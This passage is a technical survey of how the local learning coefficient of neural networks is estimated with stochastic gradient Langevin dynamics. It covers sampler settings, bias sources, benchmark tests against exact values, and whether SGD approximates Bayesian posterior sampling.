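For the loss w_1² w_2⁴, γ must be large enough to stop the sampler from drifting to a more degenerate point. The LLC is 1/2 at w* = (0, 0.5) and 1/4 on the more degenerate line w_2 = 0. When nβ is large, the loss confines w_1 to a width proportional to 1/w_2², so the low-loss region is wider at small w_2. A Langevin sampler, which follows the gradient of the log density with added noise, therefore drifts towards smaller w_2 at an average rate of 1/w_2. The Gaussian pulls it back at a rate of (γ/2)(0.5 − w_2). If γ is below 32, this pull is always weaker than the drift, so the sampler moves to the line and the estimate approaches 1/4 instead of 1/2.

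Larsson proves a general result of this kind for analytic losses. Noisy gradient descent moves from less singular towards more singular parts of a set of minimisers, and the force driving this movement grows without bound near the more singular parts.

With γ = 100, the two rates balance near w_2 = 0.46, and the sampler can stay there for a long time. But a strong pull also makes the local geometry harder to measure. The curvature in the w_1 direction at w* is 0.125, so by the previous section's formula for a curved direction, w_1 contributes 0.25 at nβ = 800 and 0.49 at nβ = 72,000. Flatter directions need a weaker pull. A loss of w^(2k) confines w to a width of about (nβ)^(−1/(2k)), and the Gaussian confines it to about 1/√γ. The loss must be the tighter constraint, so γ must be much smaller than (nβ)^(1/k). A suitable γ therefore depends on how degenerate the loss is, which is what the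 researcher is trying to measure.

As nβ grows, a pull of fixed strength γ eventually becomes too weak to keep samples near a local minimum that is not global, so γ must grow in proportion to nβ. A quartic direction then contributes 0 to the estimate in the limit instead of 1/4. With exact sampling, therefore, no choice of γ gives the LLC in the limit for a non-global minimum with quartic or flatter directions.

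Elliott and colleagues note that for any fixed nβ, a narrow enough Gaussian keeps nearly all the samples in a chosen neighbourhood. They also state that the limit for large nβ does not depend on the Gaussian's width. Over the whole parameter space, a limit that doesn't depend on the width cannot be local. In the example, γ = 100 also leads to 1/4, but only once nβ is around 10²¹.

The pull also makes the estimate depend on the choice of coordinates, unlike the LLC itself, because its strength is based on ordinary distance between weights. For example, if the loss has curvature 1 along a weight w, with nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1, this direction contributes 0.50 to the estimate. If we write w = 0.01u and apply the same pull to u, it contributes 0.045, although the model has not changed.

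Lau and colleagues rescaled two adjacent layers of small ReLU networks by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and their estimates of the local learning coefficient stayed the same up to statistical error. But they adjusted the sampler's step size for each layer by hand, using the known rescaling factor. In practice, an algorithm would have to learn this adjustment.

### Langevin steps and minibatches

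Nobody can sample exactly from a distribution over millions of weights either. The usual substitute comes from Langevin diffusion, a continuous random motion in which the weights drift towards higher probability density while noise pushes them in random directions. Under mild conditions, its long-run distribution is the target distribution. A computer has to take separate steps instead, and a step that uses the whole dataset is expensive. In 2011, Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh proposed computing the gradient on a minibatch, a method known as stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). For the localised posterior, each step is

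w_new = w + (ε/2) [γ(w* − w) − nβ × (gradient of the batch loss at w)] + √ε × η

where ε is the step size and η is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. Without the pull and the noise, this is an SGD step with learning rate εnβ/2. The full procedure is short:

```
w ← w*
losses ← empty list
repeat T times:
    draw a batch of m training examples
    add the batch loss at w to losses
    g ← gradient of the batch loss at w
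    η ← vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers
    w ← w + (ε/2) (γ (w* − w) − n β g) + √ε η
discard the early losses (the burn-in)
return n β × (mean of the remaining losses − L_n(w*))
```

In the ResNet18 experiments of Lau and colleagues, a chain of 3,000 steps with batches of 2,048 images required about 6 million single-image gradient evaluations. Using all 50,000 images at every step would have required 150 million.

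The finite step size ε makes the long-run variance of the chain too large. In a direction with curvature h, the variance is too large by a factor of 1/(1 − εP/4), where P = nβh + γ. The excess is 11% when εP = 0.4, and the chain is unstable once εP reaches 4. This formula holds only for quadratic directions. Elliott and colleagues list the size of the error in singular models as an open problem.

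The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm removes the error caused by finite step sizes by accepting or rejecting each step with a suitable probability, but it needs the loss and gradient on the full dataset. Furman and Lau accept that they lose the formal guarantee of unbiased sampling when they use minibatches instead.

Minibatch gradients add noise to the deliberate noise. If the gradients of individual examples with respect to a weight have variance s², a batch of m examples adds noise with ε(nβ)²s²/(4m) times the variance of the deliberate noise. With s² = 1 and the ResNet18 settings (ε = 2 × 10⁻⁷, nβ of about 4,600), this ratio is only 0.05%, but it grows in proportion to the step size ε.

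The procedure also estimates L_n(w) from the batch losses it computes for the gradients. Such an estimate is unbiased if the batch is independent of w. Lau and colleagues shuffle the data once and then cycle through the same batches, so after the first pass w depends on the batch. For CIFAR-10 there are about 24 batches, and a chain of 3,000 steps uses each one more than 100 times. The resulting bias is probably small when the steps are tiny.

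Hitchcock and Hoogland compute the reference loss at w* on a single batch of 500 examples. Since nβ is about 72,000 in their experiments, an error of 0.0001 in that loss would change the estimated local learning coefficient by about 7.

### Why convergence theorems for SGLD do not apply

A theorem that SGLD converges to the localised posterior would give the last two steps of the table a proper foundation. Such theorems exist, but Hitchcock and Hoogland show that their assumptions fail for deep linear networks. Many of them require the gradient of the log density to be globally Lipschitz, which means that the difference between the gradients at two points is at most a constant times the distance between the points. Others assume a function V ≥ 1 with bounded second derivatives such that, for some constant C and all w,

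|∇V(w)|² + |∇log π(w)|² ≤ C V(w)

where π is the target density. A function with bounded second derivatives grows at most quadratically. Both conditions therefore imply that the gradient of log π grows at most linearly with distance.

A deep linear network with N layers computes W_N ⋯ W_1 x, and each entry of this matrix product is a polynomial of degree N in the weights. The squared error has degree 2N, and Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that its highest terms cancel with probability zero when the inputs have a continuous distribution. The gradient of the loss therefore has degree 2N − 1, which is linear only for N = 1. That case is ordinary linear regression, where the minimum is not degenerate. The Gaussian pull adds only a linear term to the gradient, so it doesn't lower the degree.

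They also cite results showing that the discrete chain can fail outright. In 1996, Roberts and Tweedie showed that Langevin steps with exact gradients fail to converge for a class of densities whose logarithms are polynomials with degenerate critical points. In 2002, Mattingly and colleagues gave examples where the chain diverges at every step size. Hutzenthaler and colleagues proved in 2011 that the chain diverges whenever the gradient grows faster than linearly.

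For example, with the loss w⁴ and without the noise and the pull, a step multiplies w by 1 − 2εnβw². If |w| is larger than 1/√(εnβ), the step overshoots zero and lands farther from it than it started, so the next step overshoots by even more. With the ResNet18 settings above, the threshold is about 33. A chain that reached w = 66 would go to about −460 and then to about 180,000.

Gaussian noise can in principle push the chain past any threshold, including the one beyond which it grows so fast that the average over all possible chains diverges. But the tempered posterior for w⁴ at these settings is mostly within 0.15 of zero, so a chain of 3,000 steps has essentially no chance of reaching 33. The divergence theorem, though correct, may have little bearing on a short run that starts at a minimum. Divergence is more likely with larger steps or in steeper directions, and real chains do sometimes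 diverge.

More recent theory does not close the gap. *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in the Lazy Training Regime* (Oberweis and Cayci, 2025) proves exponentially fast convergence in expectation for a continuous-time model. In the lazy regime, a very wide network's weights barely move during training, so the network behaves almost like a linear model. The proof assumes regularity conditions on the loss's second derivatives and shows that, with high probability, a matrix describing the network's response to weight changes stays non-degenerate. The result is about reaching the lowest training loss, whereas estimating the LLC requires sampling around a degenerate minimum in the right proportions.

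### Local guarantees and the effective support

Hitchcock and Hoogland argue that theorists should ask whether SGLD samples correctly near its starting point, rather than try to prove that it explores the whole posterior. Existing theorems need restrictive assumptions because they cover a distribution on all of parameter space. Estimating the LLC requires sampling only in a neighbourhood of w*, and SGLD can recover known coefficients in deep linear networks, although no theorem predicts this. Yuchen Zhang and colleagues published one of the few local analyses in 2017, but they were interested in optimisation and studied how SGLD reaches and escapes local minima.

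The chains in these experiments run without a boundary, so restricting the existing theorems to a compact region would not be enough. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard the "effective support" of a chain, the region it actually explores, as the central open question.

The ResNet18 settings of Lau and colleagues show why this question is hard. In a direction where the loss is flat, a pull of γ = 1 would eventually let each weight spread with a standard deviation of 1. After 3,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁷, the standard deviation is only √(3,000 × 2 × 10⁻⁷), or about 0.024, so the number and size of the steps confine the chain about 40 times more tightly than the pull does. With the same settings, a chain started at (0, 0.5) on the loss w_1² w_2⁴ would drift only about 0.001 towards the more degenerate line, even though γ is far below 32.

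Short chains can therefore give local estimates where exact sampling would not, including at minima that are not global. But the region they explore depends on T and ε as well as γ, and its shape depends on the loss. A useful local theorem would have to identify this region and bound the difference between the chain's average loss and the average loss under the tempered posterior restricted to that region. It would also have to account for directions the chain has not had time to explore.

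## How accurate the estimates are and how they depend on sampler settings

Estimating the LLC by Langevin sampling requires choosing the effective sample size nβ, the strength γ of the pull toward the trained weights, the step size ε and the number of steps. When the loss is quadratic, the resulting error has an exact formula, which explains much of the estimator's behavior in tests against known values.

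### One quadratic direction

Recall that, with exact sampling at a minimum, a direction with curvature h contributes

nβh/(2P) = ½ × nβh/(nβh + γ)

to the estimate, where P = nβh + γ. The correct contribution is ½, and the formula gives half of that when h = γ/(nβ).

With a million examples and β = 1/log n, nβ is 72,382. If γ = 1, a direction with h = 0.001 contributes 0.493 to the estimate. At nβ = 30, a common choice for trained networks, the same direction contributes 0.015, so the estimate leaves it out almost entirely.

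The finite step size adds a second error. If w is the distance from the trained weights along this direction, each Langevin step multiplies w by 1 − εP/2 and adds noise of variance ε, so the long-run variance v satisfies

v = (1 − εP/2)² v + ε

The solution is v = 1/P × 1/(1 − εP/4). Exact sampling would give 1/P, so the last factor is the overestimate quoted in the previous section.

A third error comes from stopping the chain too early. The effect of the starting position is multiplied by 1 − εP/2 at each step, so it fades over about 2/(εP) steps. The loss depends on w², which settles twice as fast, in about 1/(εP) steps. The chain starts at the minimum of the loss, so stopping before it settles makes the estimate too low.

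### Why unequal curvatures are hard to sample

A single direction is easy to sample because ε can be chosen to suit its P, but the basic sampler uses one step size for all of a network's directions. The table gives the contributions of five directions with very different curvatures, all with γ = 1. The middle column is for a chain of 50,000 steps of size 5 × 10⁻⁸ that keeps only the last 10% of its samples.

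| Curvature h | Exact sampling, nβ = 72,382 | 50,000 steps, nβ = 72,382 | Exact sampling, nβ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.484 |
| 0.01 | 0.499 | 0.410 | 0.115 |
| 0.001 | 0.493 | 0.079 | 0.015 |
| 0.0001 | 0.439 | 0.009 | 0.001 |

No single step size suits both the steepest and the flattest directions. At the current ε, the chain overestimates the steepest direction's contribution by 10%, and it would diverge if ε were eleven times larger. The flattest direction would need about 2.4 million steps to settle.

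These two errors have opposite signs and can cancel, so if a researcher tunes ε until the total matches a known value, the sampler may still overcount the steep directions and undercount the flat ones. Lowering nβ to 30 makes sampling much easier, because P then varies by a factor of 3,000 instead of almost 900,000. But it does so by removing the flat directions from the quantity being estimated.

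Another remedy is preconditioning, which gives each weight its own step size. RMSProp, a method borrowed from optimisation, keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides the step size by the square root of that average. When the pull comes mostly from the loss, a weight with curvature h typically has a gradient of about √(h/(nβ)), so its step size and settling time are both proportional to 1/√h. With a single step size for all weights, the settling time would be proportional to 1/h. A millionfold range of curvatures therefore produces only a thousandfold range of settling times. Minibatch noise does not change this scaling if the model fits the data distribution, because the noise variance is then also proportional to h.

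A small constant in RMSProp's denominator caps the step size for weights with tiny gradients. RMSProp also rescales the step for each weight separately, so it does little to lengthen steps along a flat direction that combines many individually steep weights.

A preconditioned sampler must rescale the noise along with the gradient, or the chain samples from the wrong distribution. The formula Lau and colleagues print for their sampler rescales only the gradient. This is probably a misprint, since their estimates match the theoretical predictions.

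### Tests on deep linear networks

Deep linear networks are the main test bed because Miki Aoyagi published a formula in 2024 for their global learning coefficient. Lau and colleagues generated random networks of six sizes and estimated the coefficient at the weights that had produced the data. They drew the weight matrices at random and reduced each one to a random lower rank with probability one half. All chains used γ = 1 and batches of 500, and kept only the last 10% of the samples.

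| Approximate parameters | Layers | Widths | Step size ε | Steps | Examples n | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 93 |
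| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 54 |

The estimates followed the theoretical values over the whole range of sizes. This is impressive, since the number of parameters varied by a factor of 100,000 and the researchers tuned the settings only once per size. However, the main plot has logarithmic axes, which make an error of 10% or 20% hard to see. Some chains also diverged and were left out of the results. The failure rate at the largest size can't be calculated from its 54 runs, because limited computing power also reduced the number of runs and the paper does not separate the two causes.

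The set-up also suits the sampler because the inputs ranged from −10 to 10, which gives them a variance of 33 and makes the nonzero curvatures large. At the largest size, the step size times the number of steps is 0.001, so the chain settles only in directions with P above roughly 1,000, or h above about 0.014. A network with many weakly curved directions would be harder to measure with the same settings.

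Lau and colleagues recommend choosing the step size using the acceptance probability from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA). They compute it for a fraction of the steps, such as one in twenty, without rejecting any, and aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. They advise a larger step size when the average is below this range and a smaller one when it is above. This advice is backwards, because a low acceptance probability means that the steps are too large.

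For a quadratic loss and small steps, the acceptance probability depends mainly on the sum of (εP)³ over all directions. Steep directions dominate this sum and flat ones barely affect it. The acceptance probability can therefore show that ε is too large, but not that the chain is too short. To make sure the chain is long enough, Lau and colleagues recommend running it until the loss stops rising, and warn that even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate.

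They also compared their minibatch sampler with full-batch MALA on a ReLU network with fewer than 1,000 parameters, using datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. The two samplers gave similar estimates, so using minibatches made little difference at this scale. But both used the same step size and γ, so the comparison would not reveal an error due to γ.

### A lower bound in place of the true value

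Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest LLC among all weights that fit the data perfectly. Lau and colleagues compared it with estimates at randomly generated weights, where the true LLC may be higher. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the comparison therefore used a lower bound on the true LLC.

In a linear network with two layers of width 2 and a target of zero, every solution satisfies W_2W_1 = 0. At the solution where W_1 is the identity matrix and W_2 is zero, the loss is quadratic in the four entries of W_2, so the LLC is 2. The minimum LLC over all solutions is 1.5. Compared with that minimum, a correct estimate of 2 would look 33% too high, and an estimate that was 25% too low would look correct.

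The gap is often smaller. With two layers of width 100, a first matrix of rank 50 and an invertible second matrix, the true LLC is 5,000 and the formula gives 4,687.5, which is 6% less. The gap can be larger in networks with many layers and a low-rank target, up to nearly a factor of two when the target is zero. Lau and colleagues acknowledged the distinction and said they did not expect the coefficients to differ much.

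Hitchcock and Hoogland removed the ambiguity by constructing weights whose exact LLC they could compute. Their "special" points have the minimum LLC, so Aoyagi's formula applies. Their "generic" points are less degenerate on average. They find the LLC at generic points by recording the rank of every product of consecutive weight matrices, then solving a series of integer optimisation problems, using a result by Simon Pepin Lehalleur and Richárd Rimányi. This calculation becomes infeasible beyond about 10,000 parameters, so the tests on larger networks, with up to 100 million parameters, cover only special points.

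### Five samplers compared

Hitchcock and Hoogland tested plain SGLD and four variants at these points. RMSPropSGLD, described above, and AdamSGLD both adapt the step size for each weight, and AdamSGLD also averages the gradients over recent steps. SGHMC and SGNHT give the weights momentum and friction, and SGNHT adjusts the friction as it runs. Each test used 100 networks, one chain of 50,000 steps per network, a million examples and γ = 1.

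Every sampler reached an average relative error of about zero at some step size, but for SGLD a significant fraction of the chains diverged at those step sizes. The quadratic case predicts this when a sampler must take dangerously large steps in the steep directions to make progress in the flat ones. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less from network to network. Their advantage was clearest at one million and ten million parameters, narrower at 100 million and unclear at 100,000.

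The errors also depended on the type of point. In the small networks where both types were available, SGLD was accurate at generic points but underestimated the LLC at special ones, and raising its step size mostly caused more numerical failures. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD systematically overestimated it at generic points, and Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain why. One possible cause is that their step sizes change with the weights. Exact sampling would then require a correction term, which the published algorithms omit. SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall in these small networks, so the evidence for preferring RMSPropSGLD comes mainly from larger networks at special points.

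Both kinds of error exaggerate differences in degeneracy. SGLD's estimates are too low when the true value is low, and the adaptive samplers' estimates are too high when it is high. A drop in the estimate between two checkpoints might therefore be real but smaller than it looks.

Hitchcock and Hoogland add that deep linear networks lack some kinds of degeneracy. The LLC of these networks always equals half the codimension of the solution set (the number of independent directions that lead away from it), but in general half the codimension is only an upper bound. For example, the loss w⁴ has codimension 1 and an LLC of 1/4 instead of 1/2, and the benchmark has no cases like this.

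### Exact values outside linear networks

*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) covers some of the missing cases by giving an algorithm that computes the exact learning coefficient of any polynomial loss in two parameters.

The calculation starts by plotting each term of the polynomial as a point whose coordinates are its two exponents. The Newton polygon is the convex hull of the region above and to the right of these points. If the diagonal enters the polygon at (δ, δ), the learning coefficient is 1/δ, provided the polynomial is in a suitable form. The loss w_1² w_2⁴ gives the point (2, 4), so the diagonal enters at (4, 4) and the learning coefficient is 1/4.

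The form of the polynomial matters because (w_1 + w_2)² would give δ = 1 and a coefficient of 1, but the correct coefficient is 1/2. Replacing w_2 by w_2 − w_1 turns this loss into w_2², which gives the correct coefficient. The algorithm makes substitutions of this kind until the polynomial is in a suitable form or the algorithm has enough information to stop. The number of substitutions it needs has a proven upper bound.

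They applied it to networks that use the same 2 × 2 weight matrix in every layer, with the activation x², x³ or x⁴ and a target of zero. They then ran SGLD with one fixed setting, γ = 1, ε = 10⁻⁵ and five chains of 10,000 steps. These are the results for x²:

| Layers | Exact LLC | SGLD estimate | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
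| 4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

SGLD's estimates were too low in every case where it gave a number, and it failed numerically for three of the deepest networks with the activations x³ and x⁴. The sampler settings may explain the low estimates. In 10,000 steps of size 10⁻⁵, a weight spreads by about 0.3. With five layers, the lowest-order term of the loss has degree 62, so the loss is probably still almost flat at that distance, which would mean the chain stops before it reaches the edges of the low-loss region.

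Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues note that they did not tune the sampler settings, so their experiment shows how inaccurate an untuned sampler can be but gives little evidence of how a well-tuned one could perform.

*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives an upper bound on the LLC for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation such as swish, at points where some hidden units are redundant. Twice the redundant units' contribution to the LLC is at most a count of items. Each item's size is the order of a nonzero derivative of the activation at zero, and the number of items of each size depends on the numbers of inputs and outputs. Items are counted from the smallest up, as long as their total size does not exceed the number of input weights of the redundant units and their count does not exceed the number of output weights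 of those units.

With one input, one output and three redundant swish units, the budget is 3 and the items have sizes 1, 2, 4 and so on, with one item of each size. Two items fit within the budget, so the three units add at most 1 to the LLC, although they have six weights. With one input, the bound matches previously known coefficients, but with two or more inputs it can be higher than the true value.

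An estimate far above Kurumadani's bound would therefore be wrong, but an upper bound cannot be used to detect underestimates, which were the more common error in the tests above.

### When a low estimate is not a singularity

Regular models are also useful tests because their learning coefficient is known to be half the number of parameters. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) fitted 500 points in a short interval with polynomials of degree up to about 1,000. The estimates were below half the degree, and lower still for shorter intervals. The paper attributes this to singularities created by restricting the inputs, since different polynomials could agree on the interval. They cannot, because two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points.

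The quadratic formula gives a simpler explanation. A direction with curvature h contributes at most nβh/(2γ), so the whole estimate is at most nβ/(2γ) times the sum of the curvatures. For degree 1,000, inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, unit noise and β = 1/log n, this bound is about 178, while the true coefficient is 500.5. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, the bound is about 44. High powers of x are nearly identical on a short interval, so most combinations of coefficients have almost no curvature, and sampling cannot separate them from truly degenerate directions.

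In a second experiment, Lakkapragada estimated the LLC of a linear network that maps 100 inputs through r hidden units to 100 outputs. Theory gives 100r − 0.5r², and the curve fitted to the estimates was 87.3r − 0.429r². The fitted curve has the right shape, but its values are about 11% to 13% too low.

### Calibration without a known answer

For most networks no exact value is known, so researchers calibrate the sampler on a few checkpoints. They run short chains over a grid of values for ε and nβ and look for a plateau where the estimate hardly changes with ε. Among the settings on a plateau, they usually prefer the largest nβ, to get as close as possible to n/log n, and then the largest ε, to shorten the chains. They also check that the loss has levelled off and that separate chains agree. They then use the same settings for every checkpoint they compare.

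In the quadratic case, a plateau in the estimate as ε increases is good evidence of a gap in curvature between the directions in which the sampler has settled and those too flat to matter at that setting. If the curvatures were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the estimate would never level off, because raising ε would keep bringing new directions into it. The flat directions may still matter at a larger nβ, however.

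Calibrated settings can also be misleading about what confines the chain, as in the ResNet18 experiments. For a small transformer, typical choices are nβ = 30, γ = 0.01, ε = 5 × 10⁻⁵ and eight chains of 4,000 steps, with the first 2,500 discarded. After t steps, a chain has spread along a flat direction only as far as a pull of strength 1/(εt) would allow. Over the retained steps, that strength is between 5 and 8, far above γ. Directions with curvature below about 0.14 then contribute less than half of what they should to the estimate. Doubling the chain length would change the estimate, while lowering γ further would have almost no effect.

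By contrast, Lau and colleagues used γ = 100 and ε = 0.001 for a two-layer language model with 3.4 million parameters. At these settings the sampler settles along flat directions in about ten steps, so the pull toward the trained weights sets the size of the region it explores. Their estimates were very similar across ten training runs, which shows the procedure is reproducible. But the two sets of settings measure the loss over regions of different sizes, so the estimates are not on a common scale.

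Hitchcock and Hoogland tested whether preconditioning also helps with a language model. They trained a four-layer attention-only transformer and estimated the coefficient of individual attention heads by sampling one head's weights while keeping all the others fixed. The true values were not available, so they compared how consistent the estimates were across four step sizes between 0.0001 and 0.003. For the head they show, RMSPropSGLD gave similar curves over training at more of these step sizes than SGLD did, and its loss traces had fewer spikes.

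When the step size was too large, RMSPropSGLD failed to return an estimate, while SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate ones. In the linear networks, RMSPropSGLD degraded abruptly, with estimates far above the theoretical maximum of half the number of parameters, while AdamSGLD got worse gradually. Obvious failures like these help reveal a bad step size when the true value is unknown. But estimates that agree across step sizes can still share an error, such as the overestimates at generic points.

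### Other estimators

Estimators that avoid a reference loss at the trained weights also have problems. Toru Imai proposed one that uses the variance of nβL_n(w) over the samples instead of its mean. The two are equal for a pure power law, but in a quadratic direction with a pull, the variance contribution is 2c² if the mean contribution is c. At h = 0.01, nβ = 30 and γ = 1, the mean is 0.115 and the variance is 0.027, so this estimator underestimates the contribution of flat directions even more than the mean does.

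Takio and Suzuki propose subtracting the training loss of the posterior-averaged prediction. This gave lower bias and variance than Imai's estimator and Watanabe's two-temperature estimator in their experiments, which used two tiny models, a normal distribution with two parameters and a mixture of two Poisson distributions with three. For a large network, the method needs a second chain at β = 1, where the loss is multiplied by n instead of n/log n. With a million examples, this makes the loss about 14 times steeper, so the chain needs smaller steps. The method also requires averaging the predicted probability of every training example over the samples.

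### Absolute values and rankings

There is good evidence that the estimates are accurate in absolute terms only where the sampler was tuned on networks whose exact value is known, and almost all of these are deep linear networks. Average errors there can be close to zero. In other tests, the estimates were about 12% too low for low-rank linear networks and up to 75% too low for the polynomial networks, where the sampler was not tuned. No test has compared an estimate with the exact value for a large nonlinear network trained on real data.

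For many applications, it is enough to know which of two networks has the higher LLC. Hitchcock and Hoogland measured how often the estimates put pairs of networks in the right order. With RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, the estimates ordered networks well at smaller step sizes than were needed for accurate values. A chain that is too short lowers all the estimates, often by similar proportions, and leaves their order intact.

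That test was fairly easy, however. In the class of networks with about ten million parameters, widths ranged from 500 to 2,000 and the true LLC was always between about 0.26 and 0.47 times the width squared, so sorting by width alone would put roughly nine in ten pairs in the right order. Ranking checkpoints of a single network is harder because they all have the same width.

The polynomial networks are more informative, since they all have two parameters. SGLD correctly ordered 42 of the 45 pairs among the ten distinct exact values for which it produced an estimate, even with errors of up to 75%. In each of the three pairs it misordered, the larger exact value was at most 1.4 times the smaller.

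Rankings can still be badly wrong when networks differ in how large their curvatures are. Suppose network A has 100 directions with curvature 1, network B has 150 directions with curvature 0.001, and all their other directions are exactly flat. The true coefficients are 50 for A and 75 for B. With γ = 1 and exact sampling, the estimates at nβ = 72,382 are 50 and 74, which is the right order, but at nβ = 30 they are 48 and 2. More sampling would not correct the ranking at nβ = 30, because the error comes from nβ and γ, not the chain. A researcher can check for this by repeating the comparison at several values of nβ, with chains long enough to settle at each one. If the order changes, the ranking depends on the scale at which the researcher measured the loss.

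## Does stochastic gradient descent sample from the Bayesian posterior?

SGLD samples from the tempered posterior because it adds Gaussian noise of the right size to every step. SGD adds no noise, but its gradients are noisy because each one is computed on a small random batch. If this noise had the same effect, SGD would also sample from that posterior, and Watanabe's theorems would describe where training ends.

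### The argument

One SGD step with learning rate η is

w_new = w − η ∇L_n(w) + η × (noise)

where the noise is the difference between the gradient on all the data and the gradient on the batch. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, turn this into a sampling argument with five premises:

- The noise is Gaussian, because a batch gradient averages the gradients of S examples. Its covariance is C/S, where C is the covariance of single-example gradients.
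- C is the same at all the weights that the run visits.
- The steps are small enough for a continuous diffusion to describe them.
- Near the minimum the loss is quadratic and curves upwards in every direction.
- Training lasts long enough to reach a steady state.

The weights then settle into a Gaussian distribution around the minimum. Its covariance matrix Σ solves

ΣH + HΣ = (η/S) C

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L_n. With a flat prior, the posterior has covariance H⁻¹/n. The two have the same shape if C = s²I, meaning that the noise has the same variance s² in every direction and no correlations. The loss then need not even be quadratic, because a diffusion with such noise has a steady state proportional to

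exp(−(2S/(ηs²)) L_n(w))

This is a tempered posterior with nβ = 2S/(ηs²). For a batch size S of 128, a learning rate η of 0.1 and s² = 1, nβ is 2,560.

*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017) states the same condition on the noise. It adds that a posterior sampler visits each local minimum with probability proportional to its Bayesian evidence, exp(−F). If SGD were such a sampler, the earlier comparison between regions A and B would predict how often training ends in each.

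Mandt and colleagues checked the formula for Σ on a linear regression that predicts wine quality, and the spread of the SGD iterates matched it closely. But linear regression is a regular model, so the test gives little evidence about flat directions.

### Noise that follows the curvature

In neural networks, the noise differs greatly between directions. If the model contains the true distribution, then at the best weights the noise covariance C equals the Fisher information matrix, which equals H, the matrix of second derivatives of the population loss. Substituting C = H into the equation gives Σ = (η/2S) I for the curved directions. SGD then spreads equally far in steep and shallow directions, whereas the posterior spreads further in shallow ones.

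Suppose there are 10,000 examples and two directions, with curvatures 100 and 0.01. The posterior variances are then 0.000001 and 0.01. Mandt and colleagues derive the constant learning rate that brings SGD closest to the posterior, which is 2S/n times the number of weights divided by the trace of C. At that rate, SGD has a variance of about 0.000002 in both directions, twice too large in the steep direction and 5,000 times too small in the shallow one. Changing the learning rate scales both variances by the same factor, so it cannot change their ratio.

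This also means that the learning coefficient λ does not determine SGD's average excess loss. At a minimum where the loss is quadratic in its curved directions, λ is half the number of those directions, and a posterior sampler has an average excess loss of λ/(nβ). SGD with C = H has an average excess loss of η tr(H)/(4S), which depends on the sum of the curvatures rather than the number of curved directions.

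A different learning rate for each direction would solve the problem in principle. Mandt and colleagues prove that if each step multiplies the gradient by (2S/n) C⁻¹, the stationary distribution is exactly the posterior, under their other assumptions. But C is the covariance of n gradient vectors, so its rank is at most n, and it has no inverse in a network with more weights than examples. Mandt and colleagues suggest restoring full rank by adding a little artificial noise in every direction, which is a step towards SGLD.

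If a network fits its training data exactly under squared error, the gradient of every example is zero, so the gradient noise is also zero. SGD stops there, and no steady state with a positive temperature exists.

### Noise that moves the weights

The noise also changes from place to place, which can push the weights in a consistent direction. The model y = abx shows how. Let G be the derivative of the batch loss with respect to the product ab. One SGD step subtracts ηGb from a and ηGa from b, and multiplying out gives an exact result:

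(a² − b²)_new = (a² − b²)(1 − η²G²)

With very small steps the last factor is negligible, which is why a² − b² stayed constant in the example near the start of the report. With larger steps, batch noise keeps G² at about 1/S even after the loss has levelled off, so a² − b² shrinks by a fraction η²/S per step. It halves about every 690 steps for η = 0.1 and batches of 10, and about every 690,000 steps for η = 0.01 and batches of 100. Because ab stays near zero as this happens, the weights move along an axis towards the crossing at a = b = 0, the most singular point.

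The noise can even hold the weights at the crossing, because every batch has zero gradient there and so SGD cannot leave. Near the crossing, with a = b, each step multiplies both weights by 1 − ηG. On average the logarithm of this factor is about ηc − η²/(2S), where c is the slope that best fits the training data (taken as positive, since a negative slope only reverses the sign of b). If η/(2S) is greater than c, the weights shrink to zero. With 10,000 training examples c is typically about 0.01, so at η = 0.1 a run with batches of one example collapses and a run with batches of 100 does not. Collapsed runs end at the crossing, which is a saddle point of the training loss, whereas the posterior does not put all its probability on any single point.

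*Stochastic Collapse* (2023) reports the same kind of behaviour in trained deep networks, where gradient noise draws SGD to simpler subnetworks with vanishing or redundant neurons. It also uses this effect to explain why a long early period at a large learning rate helps later generalisation. So SGD can be biased towards degenerate weights for reasons unrelated to posterior sampling.

### Training time, momentum and weight decay

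In a direction of curvature h, the effect of SGD's starting point takes about 1/(ηh) steps to fade, where η is the learning rate. At η = 0.1, this is 10 steps for h = 1 and 10 million for h = 0.000001. The weights of a network with many nearly flat directions therefore depend partly on their initial values throughout training.

SGD can take far longer to move between minima than to settle within one. Mandt and colleagues note that the escape time typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier. At nβ = 2,560, a barrier of 0.01 in the loss multiplies the escape time by about e^25.6, or 130 billion. They use long escape times as a reason to trust the steady state within one minimum, but these are also a reason to doubt that SGD ever reaches the balance between separate regions that a comparison of free energies describes.

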